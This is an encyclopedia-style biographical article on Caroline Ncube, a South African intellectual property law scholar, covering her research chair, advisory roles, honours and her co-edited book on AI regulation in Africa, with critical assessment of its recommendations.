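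Musiza studies plant breeders' rights and geographical indications, which protect the names of products tied to a place, such as rooibos tea. In an interview republished in allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), she said that plant variety systems emphasise formal breeding and so risk overlooking farmers who select and adapt seed in their own fields. Ncube had criticised the African regional bodies for following a plant breeders' convention with similar priorities. In 2025 Ncube published her own article on food security and plant variety protection under the AfCFTA.

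The rest of the team has changed from year to year. In February 2026 the team consisted of Ncube, two postdoctoral fellows (Musiza and Elfas Torerai) and a doctoral student, Ngonidzaishe Gotora (Gotora 2026, *PG Orientation 2026*). Ghati Nyehita, who had studied how IP law could help refugee women in South Africa take part in innovation, finished her fellowship at the end of 2025.

### Advisory work

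Ncube has served as an expert for the AU, WIPO, the ECA, SADC and the AfCFTA Secretariat. She sits on the AfCFTA's Trade and Industrial Development Advisory Council, where she is one of two members from South Africa, according to the University of Cape Town. She also belongs to an AU taskforce, created in 2020, on protecting IP when researchers from different countries work together during disease outbreaks. She is a member of the African Policy, Research and Advisory Group on Science, Technology and Innovation, which took shape at a regional forum in Victoria Falls in February 2020. BusinessDay lists her as a board member of the Africa Trade Foundation, a non-profit founded in 2023 to promote trade and investment within Africa.

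These memberships show that officials value her expertise, but they are weak evidence that governments follow her advice. The best evidence of her influence is her work on the drafting teams for the AfCFTA protocol and the SADC framework on IP. Even there, the public record does not show which wording was hers, and her side lost the argument over the protocol's preamble.

The influence of these collaborations on Ncube's own scholarship is better documented. She wrote that the subject of her 2021 book came mainly from the work programme she had agreed with her colleagues on the Victoria Falls group. She also credited her work with the ECA on the AfCFTA for many of the book's arguments.

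In November 2025 she spoke at a WIPO meeting in Geneva on cooperation among developing countries. She suggested that countries that want to support their creative industries together should choose a subsector, decide what result they want, and then look for partners such as WIPO, UNESCO or a regional IP organisation. The University of Cape Town's *SARChI Intellectual Property, Innovation and Development Newsletter* (2025) reported that her ideas "resonated strongly" in later sessions. This is the chair's own account of its work, not evidence that WIPO or any government adopted the plan.

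From 2012 to 2022, Ncube taught a module on small firms, innovation and IP for a master's degree that WIPO, ARIPO and Africa University offer jointly. UCT's staff page still presents this role as current.

### Journals and honours

Ncube is a founding co-editor of the *South African Intellectual Property Law Journal*. She also sits on the editorial boards of the *Journal of World Intellectual Property*, the *African Journal of International Economic Law*, *Law, Technology and Humans* and several other journals.

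In July 2025 the chair held a five-day symposium at UCT for postgraduates and early-career researchers, which also marked ten years of the journal she co-edits. Musiza led the project. Participants presented papers, received comments from senior academics and had time set aside for writing. Several of the papers were to appear in a special issue of the journal, including some by researchers from the chair and Open AIR. This gives new scholars a route to publication in a small field, but it also means that the same circle trains, hosts and publishes some of them, which makes independent peer review more important.

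The NRF rates her B2, a rating for researchers with considerable international recognition for the quality and impact of their recent work. She joined the Academy of Science of South Africa in 2020, while writing the book on openness. According to Unisa's *Prof Caroline Ncube*, she received an Excellence Award for professors from UCT in 2023 and has supervised 14 doctoral and 32 master's graduates over her career.

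On 15 August 2024 she won the Distinguished Women Researchers award for the humanities and social sciences at the South African Women in Science Awards. She called being among the finalists "a great affirmation" (Somdyala 2024, *Winners' circle*). The national science department gives the award and also supports her chair, so the two honours are not fully independent.

### Activities in 2025 and 2026

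The chair's team gave 35 research presentations in 2025 and took part in 13 expert meetings. It also published four journal articles, two of which Ncube wrote or co-wrote, and had 11 more articles and chapters in progress. Ncube attended a meeting of the AfCFTA advisory council in Cairo and joined the first meeting of a committee reviewing how states are carrying out the trade agreement. Her conferences that year included one on copyright and the public interest in Africa and the global South, and a Canadian one on Indigenous IP, which she joined online.

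In its second term the chair has hosted a visiting researcher each year for one to three months. The 2025 visitor, Samuel Ugwumba, studies copyright in developing countries as a way of governing culture, and asks whether it gives social aims as much weight as economic ones.

Ncube travelled to Ireland and Brazil for work in 2026. She joined workshops on patents, human rights and medical technology at Maynooth University, according to the University of Cape Town's *News & Views*. One was probably the 18 June workshop on patents over technologies related to the human body, described in LCHL's *Dr. Katrina Perehudoff invited to ERC workshop on human rights* (2026). Such patents can cover implants, for example, and the owner's rights may affect a patient's treatment as well as its price.

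She also gave a graduate lecture at the University of São Paulo. The university hosted the main international congress of IP teachers and researchers from 28 June to 1 July, with about 250 participants and the theme of IP and politics (ATRIP, 2026). Ncube then represented UCT at a week-long law school in Belo Horizonte, which the Federal University of Minas Gerais ran from 27 July to 1 August with partners including universities in China, Russia and South Africa.

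The chair held a second symposium for new researchers in 2026 and published reflections on it in October. Its most recent posts, from late October and early November, were about counterfeiting in South Africa and the gap between publicly funded research in Africa and products that reach the market.

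## Writing on artificial intelligence and African law since 2023

Ncube's first article on software, in 2002, was about how copyright law treated computer programs. Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from large datasets, which may describe people's lives or include copies of their work, so lawyers must consider privacy, discrimination and control over data as well as who owns the program.

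Ncube, Oriakhogba and colleagues gathered 16 chapters in *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Africa*, which LexisNexis published in December 2023 under an open licence like that of Ncube's 2021 book. Canada's International Development Research Centre helped pay for the new book through a grant to Strathmore University in Nairobi. South Africa's National Research Foundation and Open AIR's other funders also contributed.

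The four editors (Ncube, Oriakhogba, Schonwetter and Rutenberg) wrote the first and last chapters together. Other scholars wrote the 14 chapters in between, from which the editors drew most of their closing recommendations.

### What the editors expected from AI

The editors asked whether conditions in Africa call for different AI policies from those used elsewhere, and whether African states already had suitable laws. They expected AI to help in areas including farming, medical diagnosis, energy, banking and the work of the courts. In the foreword, the economist Nagla Rizk gave the example of AgrixTech, a Cameroonian company whose app lets farmers scan plants and get treatment advice. But the editors thought Africa would gain from such tools only with better digital infrastructure, skills and law.

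They also warned that AI can reproduce racial and gender bias, spread misinformation and hate speech, and expose private information. It could deepen inequality, they wrote, especially for women, children, older people and people with disabilities. Rizk called one cause "data blindness". More than half of the residents of African cities live in informal settlements, she wrote, and national databases leave them out. A health ministry that used these databases to decide where to build clinics could overlook some of the people who most need them.

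The editors' fuller example was online trade, the subject of Ncube's doctorate. A guesthouse owner like the one in her thesis could now use software that uses data on past guests to predict what a new one will buy, and that answers questions through a chatbot. But the software may mislead the guest, collect more information than the booking requires, or store it insecurely. The editors questioned whether existing rules on data collection were still effective.

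The editors argued that the gains from AI were concentrated in the Global North, with North America and China leading in investment. Worldwide investment in AI was $91.9 billion in 2022, while the African AI sector received about $17.5 million in 2019, a gap far too large for the difference in years to explain. The editors' evidence of African progress is thinner. They counted 149 "emerging AI hotspots", most of them in universities, and mentioned a Nigerian humanoid robot called Omeife. They also noted that about a tenth of Africa's 6,500 technology start-ups worked on the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a label that covers much more than AI.

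The editors misstated their largest figure. They wrote that AI investment would reach $15.7 trillion by 2030, citing the consultancy PwC, and on the next page gave the same sum as the size of the AI market. PwC had estimated how much AI could add to the world's economic output in 2030, not how much would be spent on it. Investment would have had to grow about 170-fold in eight years to reach that sum. The editors also repeated a forecast from the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa that the continent could capture 10% of this "market" and add $1.5 trillion to its economy. That forecast is based on the same confusion, and little in the investment figures suggests that Africa was close to a 10% share.

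### Recommendations for African law

In the final chapter, the editors called the existing African approach piecemeal, a word they took from Rachel Adams and colleagues. They compared the main ways of regulating AI elsewhere. A government can write general principles, such as transparency and respect for human rights, or set rules based on how risky a use is. It can also set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Any of these can apply to the whole economy or to one sector at a time.

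The editors left each state to choose between a general law and separate laws for each sector. Either way, they wanted states to consult openly, keep the rules flexible and design them around African needs and the AU's Agenda 2063. They called for a human-centred approach and protection against bias and misuse of sensitive data, and asked investors as well as regulators to consider development and the public interest. They also wanted to balance protecting AI technology with letting people use it, giving priority to access. These last points closely resemble Ncube's earlier work on intellectual property, though the chapter was written jointly and it is not possible to tell from it who proposed them.

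Their advice on gender began with South Africa's 2020 presidential report on new technology, which they thought did not adequately address how AI could reinforce hierarchies of race and gender. They wanted policymakers to treat gender as a central issue, and recommended more women in AI work, transparent systems and better financial education. These measures are broader than a ban on discrimination because a digital lender can delete every applicant's gender from its records, but a model may still infer it from occupation or use of language and score women lower. The editors admitted that it would be hard to remove this kind of bias through regulation alone.

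On human rights, the editors wanted developers to follow the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, protect personal data and be able to explain a system's decisions. They were also concerned about the use of AI in elections and surveillance, because some African governments had used it to suppress free expression and few countries had independent oversight. They proposed international standards and a monitoring body, such as a special rapporteur under the United Nations or the African Charter, although a rapporteur can only expose abuse and cannot force a government to stop it. They also called for stronger democracy in Africa.

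Several recommendations concern access to data. The editors wanted states to bring their data laws into line with regional AI strategies, because developers need data that are available, secure and compatible across systems. They also wanted IP law to protect AI while leaving enough room for others to use and share data. They cited the AfCFTA's IP protocol in support, reading it as obliging states to protect new technologies and promote access to them. In her own 2023 book, Ncube treats such measures as optional. Her reading is probably the better guide, since she helped draft the protocol.

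Wider access to data can conflict with privacy, most obviously in health care. A diagnostic system usually needs many patient records to work well, but data protection law requires hospitals to collect and share as little as possible. The editors wanted health regulators to act before harm occurs, and to state how much privacy they are prepared to give up and why.

Indigenous knowledge raises a similar conflict. Recording a healer's methods in an AI system could preserve them when few people are left to pass them on, but it could also let an outside company exploit them. The editors considered current IP and data protection laws too weak to prevent this. They wanted communities to control the data, help oversee the technology and receive compensation for commercial products based on their knowledge. This fits Ncube's long-standing support for a separate type of right in traditional knowledge.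 But the editors did not explain how a regulator should reconcile community control with their general preference for access.

For workplaces, they wanted labour law to let firms benefit from automation while limiting job losses, intrusive monitoring and discrimination. They recommended using the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development to judge whether it does. For the legal profession, they wanted new ethics rules because those who enforce the current ones often don't understand AI well enough. They thought legal AI tools should be introduced gradually, with reliability checks at each step.

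The remaining proposals show more clearly why the editors warned against copying European law:

- **Mining:** Many African miners work on a small scale with basic tools. The editors wanted regulation to deal with these technological limits, since rules written only for large automated mines would miss them.
- **Energy:** Many households still cook with firewood and light their homes with candles. Governments would need to widen access to modern energy before AI could do much for the sector.
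- **Agriculture:** The AU's farming policies were sound, but national laws often did not match them. The editors asked the AU to coordinate its members and monitor what they do.
- **Environmental assessment:** Developers use these studies to predict the damage a project might cause. The editors wanted safeguards against bias and the informed consent of local communities beforehand, as well as clear liability if an AI tool predicts badly and damage follows.

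### The objection to regulating early

Detailed AI laws could do more harm than good in a country with few AI companies. A start-up in Kampala may be unable to afford, even in one market, the lawyers and audits that a large American company can afford in every market. Early regulation could therefore strengthen the foreign dominance that the editors want to reduce. The rules may also become outdated quickly. The editors themselves cited a report that companies were releasing large new models every month. They also cited a 2020 index that found African governments poorly prepared to regulate AI.

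Ncube and colleagues answered only part of this objection. They said that the law must leave room for African AI to develop and presented sandboxes as a way to encourage business and help regulators learn. They also warned that a sandbox can put commercial interests first and weaken protection for the public. On health care, they argued more firmly that protecting human rights must outweigh the fear that rules will freeze innovation. They did not estimate what compliance would cost small firms or say which rules could wait.

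The harms they described are a stronger argument against delaying regulation than their call for flexibility. Biased lending and political surveillance already affect people who had no say in adopting the technology, and waiting for a local industry to grow would leave them unprotected. This supports early rules for those uses, but it is a weaker argument for regulating every use of AI at once.

The editors cited President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI as a regulatory tool that a recent study had left out. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

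### African AI policy before and after the book

Africa had no common rules on AI when the editors finished writing. Egypt had adopted a national strategy in 2021 and a charter on responsible AI in April 2023, the same month Rwanda adopted its AI policy. Nigeria was still preparing a policy. Egypt's charter came closest to what the editors wanted because its drafters adapted international principles to local conditions.

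The AU's Executive Council endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024. Like the editors, its drafters wanted AI to serve African development, and they emphasized skills, data, infrastructure and cooperation between states. The strategy is not binding, so each state still has to decide what to put into law. In August 2024, South Africa's communications department published a framework for a national AI policy that covered several of the editors' general concerns, including bias, privacy and human control.

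These similarities do not show that the book influenced either document. AU experts met to develop the continental strategy in 2022, before the book came out, and South Africa's presidential commission reported in 2020. Kenya also produced a strategy for 2025 to 2030. Caroline Wanjiru Muchiri reviewed it on the blog of Ncube's research chair in July 2025, giving her own assessment rather than Ncube's.

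In 2026 the legal scholar Nomalanga Mashinini told Wits University that the gap in African AI governance is mostly in coordination and enforcement. One AI system can affect banking, privacy and employment at once, while the regulators for each field work separately. The editors had noticed a similar problem in agriculture, where AU policy and national law did not match, and had called for more training for lawmakers. But most of their proposals were for new or better rules, which will achieve little if no agency has the staff and authority to apply them.

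### A survey of African scholarship

Ncube and Thabiso Phiri, a researcher at her chair, also studied what other scholars had written about technology and African law for a handbook that Edward Elgar published in December 2023. They presented their method and some early material on technology use and privacy at an online workshop in November 2022, according to the University of Cape Town's *Event Report* (2022). More than 40 of the handbook's authors took part.

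*Afro-centric law and technology discourse* (Ncube and Phiri, 2023) is a scoping study, which maps the literature on a broad subject. Ncube and Phiri selected work written in English from an Afro-centric perspective, which covered privacy in health and biometric data, data governance, AI, gender, democracy and human rights. Development, social justice, neo-colonialism and decolonisation were strong themes, and feminist approaches were prominent.

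They concluded that the scholars, whatever their perspective, shared the central view that technology law must suit African conditions, so that it ends old patterns of extraction and does not widen inequality or the digital divide. In AI, extraction could mean that a foreign company collects data from African users, builds a product abroad and sells it back to them.

The choice of literature weakens this conclusion somewhat, because scholars who write from an Afro-centric perspective are already likely to think that African conditions should shape the law. The study also left out work in French, Portuguese and Arabic, so it may not represent scholarship in the OAPI states, for example. It is more useful as a guide to what these scholars study than as proof of a consensus across the continent.

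In 2024, two members of Ncube's team, Ghati Nyehita and Ngonidzaishe Gotora, took up the decolonial theme in a chapter they were writing on the AfCFTA's digital protocol, surveillance and AI. The pair, writing without Ncube, proposed giving communities a say in how others use their data and basing digital rules partly on ubuntu, a philosophy of shared responsibility.

### Conferences and talks since 2024

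In July 2024 the University of Cape Town held a three-day conference on AI and law, which it described in its *Quarterly Update* (2024) as the first of its kind in Africa. Ncube organised the sessions on AI and intellectual property, for which the programme, *International Interdisciplinary Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law* (University of Cape Town, 2024), lists 12 papers. Donrich Thaldar asked whether anyone can own the data AI runs on, and Rafia Akram de Gama asked how large language models would change the exceptions that allow some copying without permission. Helen Chuma-Okoro looked to traditional knowledge for lessons on who should own AI-generated works.

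Ncube chaired these four sessions and a talk by Melissa Omino on AI and data in African languages. She also chaired and spoke on the closing panel about the AI book, where the editors and contributors said that AI had become more important in Africa since the book came out.

Her later public work on AI has mainly been at WIPO in Geneva. In October 2025 she moderated a panel on how far existing law deals with synthetic media, which are images, sound and video made or altered with AI. If someone uses AI to copy a singer's voice in an advertisement, for example, the singer might rely on privacy or image rights, and misled customers on consumer protection law. A state may therefore have useful remedies before it passes an AI law. The panel's views were not necessarily Ncube's.

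Ncube gave her own views at the November 2025 meeting on cooperation among developing countries. According to the University of Cape Town, she named the authorship of work made with AI as a current problem for the creative industries, alongside online infringement and user-generated content. The university's account does not include her view on who should own such work.

One possible answer is Ukraine's law, which the chair's newsletter had described in 2024. It creates a separate 25-year right in computer-generated material. The right can belong to the program's authors or its lawful users, and it applies only if they lawfully used any existing works that went into the material. The public interest test in Ncube's earlier work would require an African state to ask first whether its people would gain more from such a right than from leaving the material free for anyone to use.
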